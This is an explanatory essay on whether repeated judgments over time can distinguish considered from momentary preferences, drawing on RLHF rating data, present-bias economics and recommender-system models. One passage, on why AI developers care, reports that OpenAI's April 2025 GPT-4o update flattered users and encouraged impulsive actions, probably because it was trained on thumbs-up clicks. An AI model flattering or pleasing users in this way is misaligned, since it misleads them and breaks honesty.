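# Can Repeated Judgments Tell Considered Preferences from Momentary Ones?

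## Repeated judgments and the four reasons they change

People often judge the same thing differently on different days. Psychologists, survey researchers and software designers study this through re-rating, which means asking a person to rate the same item again. This produces a longitudinal record, which is a set of judgments of the same items by the same person at two or more times. Some of these judgments may express what the person values, while others express impulse, mood or error. Researchers disagree about whether a longitudinal record can show which are which.

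*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same chatbot exchange three times on a 100-point scale. A user had typed "Hello" and the chatbot had returned a stock greeting. The annotator gave the exchange 10, 50 and 100. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgments.)

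Film ratings vary in the same way, but less. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same answer, about half moved between two answers, and 15% used three or more. Moral judgments also change, though they might seem likelier to be steady. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge the same acts three times, six to eight days apart, in a series of sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save others. They then looked for explanations of the instability.

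### Four causes that can produce the same numbers

**Random error** scatters a person's ratings around an unchanged view, in no consistent direction. Jasberg and Sizov model ratings this way, as draws from a personal distribution centred on a true value. Some error comes from carelessness. In the data of Ghafouri and colleagues, another annotator gave 47 on one occasion and 1 on another to a chatbot answer that merely repeated the user's prompt. The researchers took the 47 as a sign that the annotator had not read the answer properly.

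**A passing state** is a condition such as hunger, low mood or temptation that pushes judgment one way while it lasts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. Unlike error, a state has a direction and can recur, so someone who overrates restaurants when hungry will do so again the next time they miss lunch. But whether a change is classed as a state or as error depends partly on what the researcher recorded. Jasberg and Sizov list mood among the sources of their scatter, and a researcher who had logged moods could have attributed some of that scatter to passing states instead of error.

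**A real change of mind** happens when a person learns something or thinks further. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight people for two weeks of ordinary chatbot use and asked them to rate answers twice, first immediately and then an average of about two days later. One participant, an estate agent, had passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence. A colleague told her that the policy no longer existed. She checked, found that the colleague was right, and thought less of the answer. She was not being inconsistent, because she had learned something new. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the general problem in terms of test–retest reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements of a thing agree, assuming that the thing has not changed. We cannot tell from two conflicting ratings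 alone whether that assumption held.

**Outside influence** is anything outside a person that changes their judgment, including advertising, friends, the design of a screen, and the person or system asking the question. Even asking for a rating can affect the answer. In an experiment with photographs of European landmarks, *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) reports that ratings became markedly more variable in the fifth round, and attributes this to tired respondents who had begun to answer at random. Asking can also push judgments in a particular direction. A participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she grew more sceptical of its praise. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts may have made people more critical.

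That last case also counts as a change of mind, since what she noticed may well have been true. The four causes can overlap, and all of them can affect a single rating.

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant whether she should leave her job, and it encourages her to resign. She scores the answer 70 on Monday, 40 a week later and 45 the week after that. Four different explanations would fit these scores. Her view may have stayed at about 52, her average, with each score off by less than 20 points. This is plausible, since Ghafouri and colleagues found gaps of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored. Ana may instead have quarrelled with her manager on the first Monday and been calm on the other two. She may have worked out after the first score that her savings would last only two months. Or the app may have started showing her other users'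 average, which was 42, after she gave her first score.

A fourth rating would help a little. A score of 43 would be some evidence against random error, but it would fit explanations based on the savings or the displayed average equally well. A return to 70 would be evidence against the savings explanation, but it would not show whether Ana had slipped or had quarrelled again. To learn more, an observer needs facts from outside the series, such as a diary, a log of what the app displayed, or Ana's own account.

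Ghafouri and colleagues met this limit in real data. They took 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by probable cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion to report. The three scores for the greeting belong in this group. They attributed another 14 to people applying different standards on different days. One annotator, for instance, scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps finding it balanced on one day and evasive on the other. The average gap was 36.5 points among the non-attitudes and 33.1 among the shifting standards, too similar to tell the two groups apart. The researchers separated them by looking at what people were rating. This is reasonable, but the sorting then depends on their judgment of which exchanges a person could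 plausibly have a view about.

### What makes a preference considered

A momentary preference is what a person favours under the mood, temptation or attention of the moment. A considered preference, or reflective preference, is what a person favours after adequate information and thought, and stands by. Writers commonly look for three marks of a considered preference: it lasts, it is informed, and the person endorses it, meaning they say on reflection that they stand by it. These marks often occur together, so it is easy to treat one as proof of the others. A longitudinal record is direct evidence only of whether a preference lasts, which is not part of the definition. People expect considered preferences to last because someone with good reasons for a view should still hold it a week later.

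A smoker might want a cigarette after dinner every evening for twenty years and wish he did not. If someone asked him each night how much he wanted one, he would say nine out of ten, so his answers would be very steady. They would also be informed, because he knows what smoking does to him. But he does not endorse the craving. Kanwal and Tran would place the craving among short-term wants and the wish to be rid of it among higher-order preferences, which concern the motives a person wants to act on. The craving would not become a higher-order preference however many more evenings it recurred.

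The smoker's craving would probably also pass all the richer tests of consistency that Ghafouri and colleagues built. They expect a "genuine" preference to last, to survive changes of wording, to predict behaviour and to fit with the person's related attitudes. The tests are meant to separate real attitudes from empty answers, so this is no objection to them, but it means that a preference can be "genuine" in Ghafouri and colleagues' sense without being considered.

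A person can also fully support a preference while lacking relevant information. In an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and a chatbot answered their questions about it. They rated the service on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Among those who had talked to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. If the buyers had never learned this, many might have kept giving and defending the higher rating.

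The estate agent is the reverse case. From the minute she checked the chatbot's answer, her lower opinion of it was informed, and presumably she stood by it. A rule that counted only long-held judgments would have kept her mistaken opinion and discarded the corrected one. So lasting is neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to be considered. Endorsement is an imperfect test too, because it can also be momentary. The smoker, for example, might defend cigarettes at a party.

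### Two meanings of "preference reversal"

Psychologists and economists use "preference reversal" for two largely unrelated phenomena. In the first, a person's ranking changes with how the question is asked. For example, someone may pick answer A over answer B when seeing them side by side, but give B the higher score when rating each on a numerical scale. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this finding to work by psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. The reversal can happen without any time passing or any change in the person.

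A ranking can also flip with time while the question stays the same. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Kanwal and Tran describe the general pattern, in which people plan to wait while both rewards are far off, then take the earlier one when it is close. The usual explanation is present bias, which means giving immediate rewards more weight than steady discounting of later ones would explain.

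The effects of time and format are easy to confuse in a longitudinal record whose format changes. A shop that collects star ratings in March and tracks purchases in June may find that a customer's ranking of two products has flipped. Either the three months or the switch from rating to choosing could explain the flip.

### Why AI developers care

Developers commonly train AI models on a single judgment, given right after an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will favour. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers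 more likely.

The judgments used in this process contain little information. Usually a rater compares two answers and marks which is better, sometimes on a scale that also records by how much. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, but the reward model still received only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert adds that the method treats a rater's successive judgments as independent, although preferences can shift over a long labelling session. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so these datasets lack the series of ratings that might expose a problem. If Ana had been a rater, for example, the developer would have had only the 70.

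Ordinary users supply judgments too, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model that added these clicks as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had made several changes at once and could not attribute the result to any one of them, but it thought the clicks had probably contributed, because user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

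Training pools the judgments of many people, which cancels errors that are as often too high as too low. Pooling does not correct a shift that most raters share, such as satisfaction with advice whose faults they have yet to discover. Gebreegziabher and colleagues point out that raters often give feedback before they have acted on an answer or checked it. The problem is limited, however, because human feedback is now one part of a longer training process in which developers also reward models for answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics. According to Lambert, human preferences matter most for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify. Asking the same person for a second judgment could be useful in those areas.

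It would also raise the question of which opinion to use. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks this about moral preferences that shift over time, and concludes that the choice depends on why they shifted. Four views answer the question differently. One holds that people show their considered preferences when temptation is distant, so a choice made well in advance deserves more trust than the same choice made with the reward at hand. Another holds that most change is random error around a steady preference, so the average of Ana's three scores is a better guide than any one of them. A third holds that people form preferences when they are asked or have to choose, and that Ana may have had no view of the answer's worth until the app asked her for a number. The fourth holds that no pattern in the ratings can settle which judgments to use, and that people must say which ones they stand by.

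## The view that considered preferences show when temptation is distant

Someone who orders an office snack a week ahead is not yet hungry for it and cannot smell the alternatives. At the counter on the day, they may be hungry and able to smell the other snacks. One way to interpret a longitudinal record of such choices is to trust the advance choice over the immediate one.

There are good reasons to hold this view. A person choosing for next Tuesday usually knows what the options are and will live with the result, so they have good reason to choose well. They lack only the prospect of pleasure in the next few minutes. If their choice flips when that prospect appears, and nothing else has changed, then immediacy probably flipped it. Few people would say that being within reach is a good reason to eat a snack. People also tend to make their advance choices easier to keep when they can, for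 example by setting up automatic transfers into savings accounts or by not buying biscuits.

The view also helps with the case of the smoker, whose evening answers never varied. Suppose a researcher also asked him each morning whether he wanted to smoke that night, and he said no. The two sets of answers would conflict, and on this view the morning answers would show his considered preference. A useful record would therefore need judgments made at different distances from temptation, not just many made at the same distance.

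### From Strotz to the present-bias formula

The economist Robert Strotz gave the idea its modern form in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He imagined a person planning how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. He concluded that a person free to revise the plan later would generally not keep to it, even if their tastes and means turned out exactly as expected.

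People's plans can change because of how they discount the future. If Strotz values champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, it matters as much to him in March as in August. But if its importance depends on how far away the day is, it will grow as the day approaches, and his plans may change. Strotz showed that plans are sure to stay the same only under a constant rate of discounting, where each extra year of delay shrinks the value of a pleasure by the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weights in 1956 as they will when 1957 arrives.

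Strotz thought that most people start out with a different pattern, overvaluing whatever is close in time. He saw evidence of it in their willingness to give up interest to restrict their own later choices. Savers joined Christmas clubs despite the low interest, and Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He would let people decide how to divide their money between saving and spending for the rest of their lives, provided the plan started a couple of years later. He worried about decisions that bring a gain soon and a loss later.

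The formula that economists now use came to the subject indirectly. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person at different times. If a reward is worth v when it arrives, then:

value now = v

value at a delay of t periods = βδ^t·v

The number δ (delta) represents steady discounting, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each period of delay. The number β (beta) represents present bias, which reduces the value of every delayed reward once, by the same proportion however long the delay. When β is 1, there is no present bias. One of Laibson's graphs uses β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives weights of 1, 0.594 and 0.588 to rewards now, one period away and two periods away. Value falls by about 41% in the first period and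 by only 1% in the next.

Suppose Ben has β = 0.6 and, to keep things simple, δ = 1. Fruit gives him 3 units of value when he eats it and 6 later, through better health. Chocolate gives him 7 when he eats it and nothing later. A week ahead, all of these rewards are in the future, so β cuts them all:

fruit = 0.6 × (3 + 6) = 5.4

chocolate = 0.6 × 7 = 4.2

He orders fruit. When the snack trolley arrives, the pleasure of eating is immediate and escapes the cut, while the health benefit does not:

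fruit = 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6

chocolate = 7

He takes the chocolate. Nothing about either snack has changed, and he has learned nothing new.

Ordinary impatience would not produce this switch. If Ben had no present bias but halved the value of a reward for each period of delay, and the health benefit arrived one period after the snack, fruit would be worth 6 to him at the counter and chocolate 7. A week ahead, both values would be smaller by the same proportion, so he would choose chocolate both times. Some present-biased people would not switch either. With these rewards, Ben would take the chocolate only if his β were below two-thirds. At β = 0.7, fruit would be worth 7.2 to him on the day, so he would choose fruit both times despite his bias. A switch can therefore be evidence of present bias, but two matching choices do not rule it out.

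The same arithmetic applies to chores. In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, described a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expected that on 1 February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, and that on 1 April most people would put the work off. For someone with Ben's β, eight hours in two weeks' time weigh only as much as 4.8 hours today. (Experimenters have since compared advance and immediate choices directly.)

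O'Donoghue and Rabin also distinguished sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, from naive people, who do not. Only a sophisticated person has a reason to lock the chocolate away, because a naive person expects to choose fruit when the time comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give the example of someone who predicts hundreds of times that she will start a diet tomorrow. Her predictions are wrong, though they may still accurately reflect what she values. A researcher who asks people what they *will* choose next week, rather than what they would like to choose, could therefore count the same mistake hundreds of times.

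O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that even mild day-to-day impatience must be mostly about the present moment, rather than a steady discounting of the future. In their example, Johnny cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted at that rate every day, a pleasure one year away would be worth 0.99^365 of the same pleasure today, or about 2.6%. Nobody, they write, cares 40 times more about now than about next year.

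### Why many economists side with the long-run preference

Economists usually judge what is good for a person by what that person chooses. This doesn't settle what is good for Ben, because he picks fruit on one day and chocolate on another. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion for such cases. They recommend "long-run utility", which means ranking the options as the person would if β were 1. For Ben, this gives fruit 9 and chocolate 7. This criterion leaves δ unchanged, so if someone steadily cares less about later years, that preference still counts.

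One reason for treating β differently from δ is that β has nothing to do with the snacks. Chocolate gets extra weight only when Ben can eat it at once. On each of the seven days before, he ranks fruit ahead by the same margin. If he were asked on any day to choose a rule for all his Tuesdays from the following week on, he would choose fruit. In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the long-run perspective as what a fully informed person would wish now about their future behaviour. That comes close to the usual definition of a considered preference.

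Another reason is that the long-run criterion often agrees with a more cautious one. Economists who study these conflicts commonly treat a person at each date as a separate "self". Under the Pareto criterion, one outcome is better than another only if at least one self gains and none loses. This criterion cannot rank Ben's options for a single snack, since last week's self wants fruit and today's wants chocolate. But suppose he will have a snack today and another tomorrow, with all health benefits arriving next week. From today's point of view, fruit on both days is worth 3 + 0.6 × (3 + 6 + 6) = 12, while chocolate on both days is worth 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 11.2. Tomorrow's self also does better with fruit on both days, by 10.2 to 7, although each self would take chocolate if it could decide only for its own day. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two criteria frequently lead to the same conclusions,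 and they expect economists to eventually settle on long-run utility.

But someone can use the formula without accepting this criterion. Laibson used it to study credit cards and other forms of instant borrowing. He argued that homes, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell protect people from their own later impatience, and that instant credit removes this protection. With β = 0.6, he calculated that a typical consumer would need a payment worth 9% of output to accept the change willingly. But he measured this loss by the consumer's preferences at that moment, including their present bias. He noted that if β were close enough to zero, the consumer would be better off with instant credit by this measure, because they could spend nearly everything at once. That would presumably be a very bad outcome under the long-run criterion.

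### Objections to the long-run criterion

Strotz himself thought the ethical question of whose preference should win might be unanswerable. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate and knows that each year the eldest surviving brother will die and the next will take over. He might try to bind his successors, or favour some brothers while he still can, but it is not obvious that his wishes should outrank theirs. Strotz's advice about trusting plans that start in a couple of years was based partly on practical reasons.

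People can also be inconsistent over time without making any mistake. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a properly forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being on future days, not only about the pleasures those days contain, and is therefore bound to be inconsistent.

A three-day case shows how this can happen. Suppose Mia's well-being on any day equals that day's pleasure, plus half her well-being on the next day, plus a quarter of her well-being on the day after that. Wednesday is the last day, so her well-being then is just Wednesday's pleasure. On Tuesday it is Tuesday's pleasure plus half of Wednesday's. On Monday it is Monday's pleasure, plus half of Tuesday's, plus half of Wednesday's, because Wednesday's pleasure counts for a quarter directly and another quarter through Tuesday's well-being. So on Monday she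 gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight, but on Tuesday she gives Wednesday only half as much weight as Tuesday. The present-bias formula gives the same weights when β = 0.5 and δ = 1. But Mia changes her mind because on Monday she cares about her well-being on Tuesday, which depends partly on Wednesday, and not because she is tempted.

This does not show that Ben's choice of chocolate was considered, but it does mean that a switch between advance and immediate choices is not enough to show that the immediate one was unconsidered. Anyone who sides with the advance choice needs a further reason, such as Ben's regret.

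In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to avoid taking sides. Under their rule, an analyst treats one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the timing or other conditions of the choice. The analyst can set aside choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Ben's two choices conflict, so the analyst can't rank fruit against chocolate. A stale chocolate bar worth 6 now and nothing later would still rank below the fresh one, because Ben would reject it both a week ahead (3.6 against 4.2) and on the day (6 against 7).

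The preferences the rule accepts are hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle the cases where people want help. It would probably leave the smoker's cigarette unranked for twenty years. The rule works better when people can choose between bundles. If Ben were offered a bundle of two days of fruit or one of two days of chocolate, he would choose the fruit both in advance and on the first day, so an analyst could count that preference without deciding whether to trust his earlier or later judgment.

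Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that economists who correct people's choices for bias picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, whose true preferences should appear once the shell's errors are removed. They saw no good reason to think that such an agent exists. They discussed a cafeteria where customers tend to pick whichever dish is at the front. A customer with perfect reasoning, memory and willpower might still find cake more appealing when it is on display, without making any error of reasoning. Correcting errors would then not reveal a single preference between cake and fruit.

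The objection also applies to advance choices. Ben ordered his fruit in a particular setting, perhaps on a form that listed the healthy snacks first, and he might have ordered something else on a different form. With enough choices, a researcher can use the formula to estimate β and δ separately, but the researcher's decision to call β an error and δ a taste doesn't come from the data.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that distance from temptation uncovers a preference that was there all along.

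It counts less against a modest version of the view, on which an advance choice is good evidence of a considered preference when the person also endorses that choice, for example by paying to be held to it.

Advance choices can also be mistaken. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn researchers not to confuse present bias with projection bias, which means mispredicting one's future tastes. Ben orders his snack after lunch, when he is full, and may underestimate how hungry he will be next Tuesday. If so, his switch to chocolate corrects a bad forecast. The later choice may also rest on better information, as the estate agent's revised opinion of the chatbot's answer did. A person who chooses in advance avoids temptation but may lack knowledge that comes only from being in the situation.

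### What session length hides

Online platforms have very large records of users' choices over time, but mostly of immediate ones, such as whether to watch one more video. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. They use a mathematical model to show why a platform that wants its users to be happy could still misjudge what they want.

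In the model, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a forward-looking side, "system 2". The researchers assume the long-run criterion, treating system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. The user sees a stream of items. With probability p, an item triggers system 1 and the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Items that system 2 wants are worth v̄ on average, and each item takes up time the user could have spent on something else, worth W. Once system 2 has had enough, further items have no value to the user but still take up that time.

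For a user who visits at all, the average session length T and the average net benefit S are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers those the user watched because they were hooked. Both kinds add to session length, but the unwanted items reduce the benefit.

If v̄ = 3 and W = 1, the average session on a platform with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 has four wanted items and one unwanted item, and the user gains 7. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, the average session still has five items, but only two are wanted and the user gains 1. Better statistics on session length would not distinguish the two platforms, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged.

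A platform that kept increasing session length could do real harm before noticing. Suppose it starts from q = 0.5 and makes its items steadily more "moreish", Kleinberg and colleagues' word for a high p. Sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, when they average six items and the user's net benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user does better by staying away, so engagement drops from its peak to zero. The researchers compare this to people who quit social media "cold turkey" after using it heavily.

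They accept that moreish content can be good for people. Some content that hooks people is also more valuable to them, so a moderate amount can leave them better off. Long sessions can also mislead a platform when nobody is hooked, as when a series of instructional videos takes an hour to explain what a short one could have covered. A platform cannot tell these situations apart by watching people within a session.

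The researchers suggest that platforms look for other evidence. A platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay, or insert a break and see who leaves. People who are still interested should mostly carry on, while those who were only hooked can stop. It could also count how many people come back. In the model, system 2 alone decides whether to open the app, before any item can hook the user. Opening the app is therefore something like an advance choice, and staying on it is a series of immediate ones.

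### Inferring value from return visits

In 2024, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues developed this idea into a method in *System-2 Recommenders*. They accepted that impulse can bring people back to an app as well as keep them on it, but assumed that its effect fades quickly. Someone who enjoyed an evening of celebrity gossip may check the app again within hours, while someone who learned to fix a bicycle may remember the app for days.

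They model the rate at which a user arrives at time t, written λ(t), as follows:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t − s)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t − s))]

The sum runs over all the user's past visits, each at some time s. The constant μ is the rate at which the user would turn up anyway. Each past visit adds a quickly fading impulse term and a slowly fading value term. The numbers a₁ and a₂ give the expected number of extra visits that a session triggers through each route, and depend on how well its content matched the user's impulsive and considered tastes. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are the rates of fading, with b₁ larger than b₂. (Agarwal and colleagues write these rates as β, but they have nothing to do with present bias.)

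In their simulations the researchers set μ to 0.3, b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1. Suppose time runs in days and a user has made one previous visit. If it was a gossip session, let a₁ be 0.4 and a₂ be 0.1. If it was a repair lesson, let the two values be the other way round. The expected rates of return, in visits per day, are then:

| Time since the visit | After gossip | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.00 | 1.10 |
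| One day | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Two days | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The gossip session and the lesson each directly trigger half an extra visit on average, so only the timing of those visits distinguishes them. Gossip produces the higher rate of visits for about the first 11 hours, and the lesson produces the higher rate after that. A system that observed many sessions with different content could infer the user's two sets of tastes from the timing of visits, then recommend items that match the slower-acting set.

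Agarwal and colleagues proved that this is possible in principle. Their model is identifiable, which means that two different sets of tastes and fading rates cannot produce the same pattern of arrivals. They also proved that a standard estimation method, maximum likelihood, approaches the right answer as data accumulate. The proofs require several conditions:

- The two fading rates must be positive and different from each other.
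- The platform must already have an accurate numerical description of each item, and a session's effects must depend on that description in a simple, known way.
- Sessions must be varied enough to reveal the user's taste for every feature of the content, and for at least one stretch of time the selection on offer must stay fixed.
- What the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before.

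The last condition is hard for a real recommender system to meet, because it may well show different items to someone who has been away for a month. The proof also shows only that an observer can separate a fast component from a slow one. The researchers assumed from the start that the slow component represents value, as its label implies.

They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. It recovered the simulated user's tastes well when the two fading rates were far apart, but poorly when the rates were equal. Recommendations based on the estimated considered tastes achieved the highest benefit possible in the simulation. Recommendations based on both sets of tastes combined, as a stand-in for engagement, achieved roughly half that benefit when the two sets conflicted even slightly. These results show that the estimation works if people behave as the model assumes.

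The amount of data is also a concern. The test that varied the fading rates used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated user. A real person who opened an app 20 times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from people who behave alike, though it would then be estimating the tastes of a group.

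### Slow decay as value or habit

The method depends on people returning in the long run because they got something worthwhile. Smoking is an obvious difficulty, because each cigarette makes later ones more likely over months and years. The method would treat this strong, slowly fading effect as a sign of value. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addiction out of their model. They also accept that users might keep returning without meeting their long-term goals, but cite earlier evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect their method to be a better guide than engagement on average.

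That may be right for many products, but habit can cause trouble without amounting to addiction. Economists use "habit formation" to mean that past consumption changes how much a person gets from consuming now, and O'Donoghue and Rabin list it among the things researchers have mistaken for present bias or for evidence against it. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave habit formation out of their model, but they note research suggesting that it may play a major part in overuse of digital media. Someone who has opened an app at every bus stop for years could show a very slow decay while getting little value from the app.

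Return visits can also understate a service's value, because some useful services remove the need to return. A person who gets a clear answer to a tax question may not come back until the following year, and a couple who meet through a dating app may both delete it.

More recent work has not settled the matter with real users. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, also relied on simulation. Each simulated user combines a habitual learner, which repeats whatever was rewarded before, with a planner that looks ahead. Users who found most content addictive mostly settled into compulsive use when the recommender was built to maximise engagement. Adding a second component that was rewarded when users stayed away from content reduced compulsive use, although in an early version many users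 left the platform altogether. When both components learned from every interaction, more users settled into a mixture of social media and healthier activities.

In this simulation, lasting use can reflect habit, whereas Agarwal and colleagues take lasting effects as a sign of value. Each result follows from how the researchers designed their simulated users, so neither simulation can show which interpretation fits real people. Livella and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic data as a limitation.

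A test on real users would need some evidence of value besides the visits themselves, such as choices that users openly make in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many people voluntarily add break reminders to their feeds. If the number rises as a platform pushes for longer sessions, the extra time is probably unwelcome. O'Donoghue and Rabin give reasons for caution about such evidence, since people also restrict themselves for other reasons, and some choices only look like restrictions. A shopper who buys small packets of snacks may be guarding against overeating, or may just underestimate each week how many they will want. Reminders would also miss naive users, who sincerely expect to stop after one video and so see no reason to set a limit, even if they have often been wrong before.

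## The view that most change is random error around a steady preference

Someone who gives a film four stars in March and three in April may have felt the same about it throughout, and hesitated between the two scores both times. On this view, most of the variation in a person's ratings over time is of this kind, so there is little point in explaining each rise and fall. It is better to collect several ratings and average them.

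The idea comes from classical test theory, which psychologists use to judge how precise a test is. Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, applies it to single survey questions. The basic equation is:

rating = true score + error

A person's true score is the average answer they would give if they could be asked the same question many times without remembering it or changing their mind. Errors push individual answers above or below that average and are unrelated to the true score. Reliability is the variation in true scores divided by the variation in answers.

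Averaging reduces these errors slowly. If Ana's scores for the advice about her job typically miss her true score by 15 points, the average of three scores will typically miss by 15/√3, or about 9. To bring that down to 5, she would have to score the advice nine times.

Reliability also depends on how much the items being rated differ. Suppose a person's film ratings have an error variance of 0.1. If the films range from dreadful to superb, and the true scores have a variance of 1, reliability is 1/1.1, or 0.91. If the same person rates only films they expect to like, the variance of the true scores might be 0.2, and reliability would fall to 0.67 even though they rate just as carefully.

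### Random answers or vague questions

The main dispute about this view began with opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans about the same policies several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Converse also noticed that people's first answers were as good a guide to their third answers as their second answers were. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been the better guide.

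Converse inferred that some people had firm opinions and kept them, while the rest had no opinion and answered as if tossing a coin. This account almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, on which he thought fewer than a fifth of people had a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well, and he allowed that a small number of people had truly changed their minds on those.

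Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions for people's inconsistent answers. A person with a settled view may still find it hard to match that view to vague wording and a handful of answer categories, and may choose a different category next time. Achen estimated the size of this error, applied the estimates to Converse's results, and concluded that vague questions explained nearly all the inconsistency. He also found only slight differences between groups of people in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public divides sharply into people with opinions and people without. He pointed out that Converse had needed to revise the questions before putting them to members of Congress, who found the simple wording hard to answer.

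These explanations are hard to distinguish using the answers alone. On a question whose two sides have equal support, if 30% of people have firm opinions and the other 70% pick a side at random, 65% will take the same side twice (the 30% plus half of the rest). That matches Converse's 13 in 20. But about 65% will also take the same side twice if everyone has a firm opinion and reports the wrong side about 23% of the time. Most people will report their real opinion both times, and a few will report the wrong side both times.

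A third interview would not distinguish the two explanations, since under either one 47.5% of people would take the same side all three times. Their predictions first differ at the fourth interview, when 39% of people would have taken the same side every time if Converse's account were right, and 36% if Achen's were.

If Achen is right, the average of many answers approaches what the person thinks, but if Converse is right, for many people it approaches the midpoint of the scale and means nothing. For example, the three scores for the chatbot's greeting average 53, which may not represent any opinion.

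Some outside evidence supports Converse's explanation. He found that people who had raised an issue themselves earlier in the interview gave much steadier answers to the set questions about it. If vague wording made answers unstable, it should have affected these people too. But people who care about an issue may also be better at working out what a vague question means, so both explanations could be partly true.

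### How often people change for good

Converse and Achen agreed that little of the change in their data was lasting. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, checked this on a much wider range of questions, using 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from views on abortion to how often people went to bars. Their data came from the General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 interviewed several groups of American adults three times each over four years.

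Kiley and Vaisey tested, in effect, whether averaging people's answers is a good idea. If people vary around a steady position, the average of their first two answers should best predict the third. If they change for good, the second answer should predict it better, because the first is out of date. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the second answer's share of the predictive weight, which they called φ (phi). A φ of 0.5 means that the two earlier answers are equally useful, and a φ of 1 means that only the second matters. Most of their estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183 measures, they found no evidence of lasting change.

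One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had steady views and had each answered in error once, about half, or 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treated the 18 extra people, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

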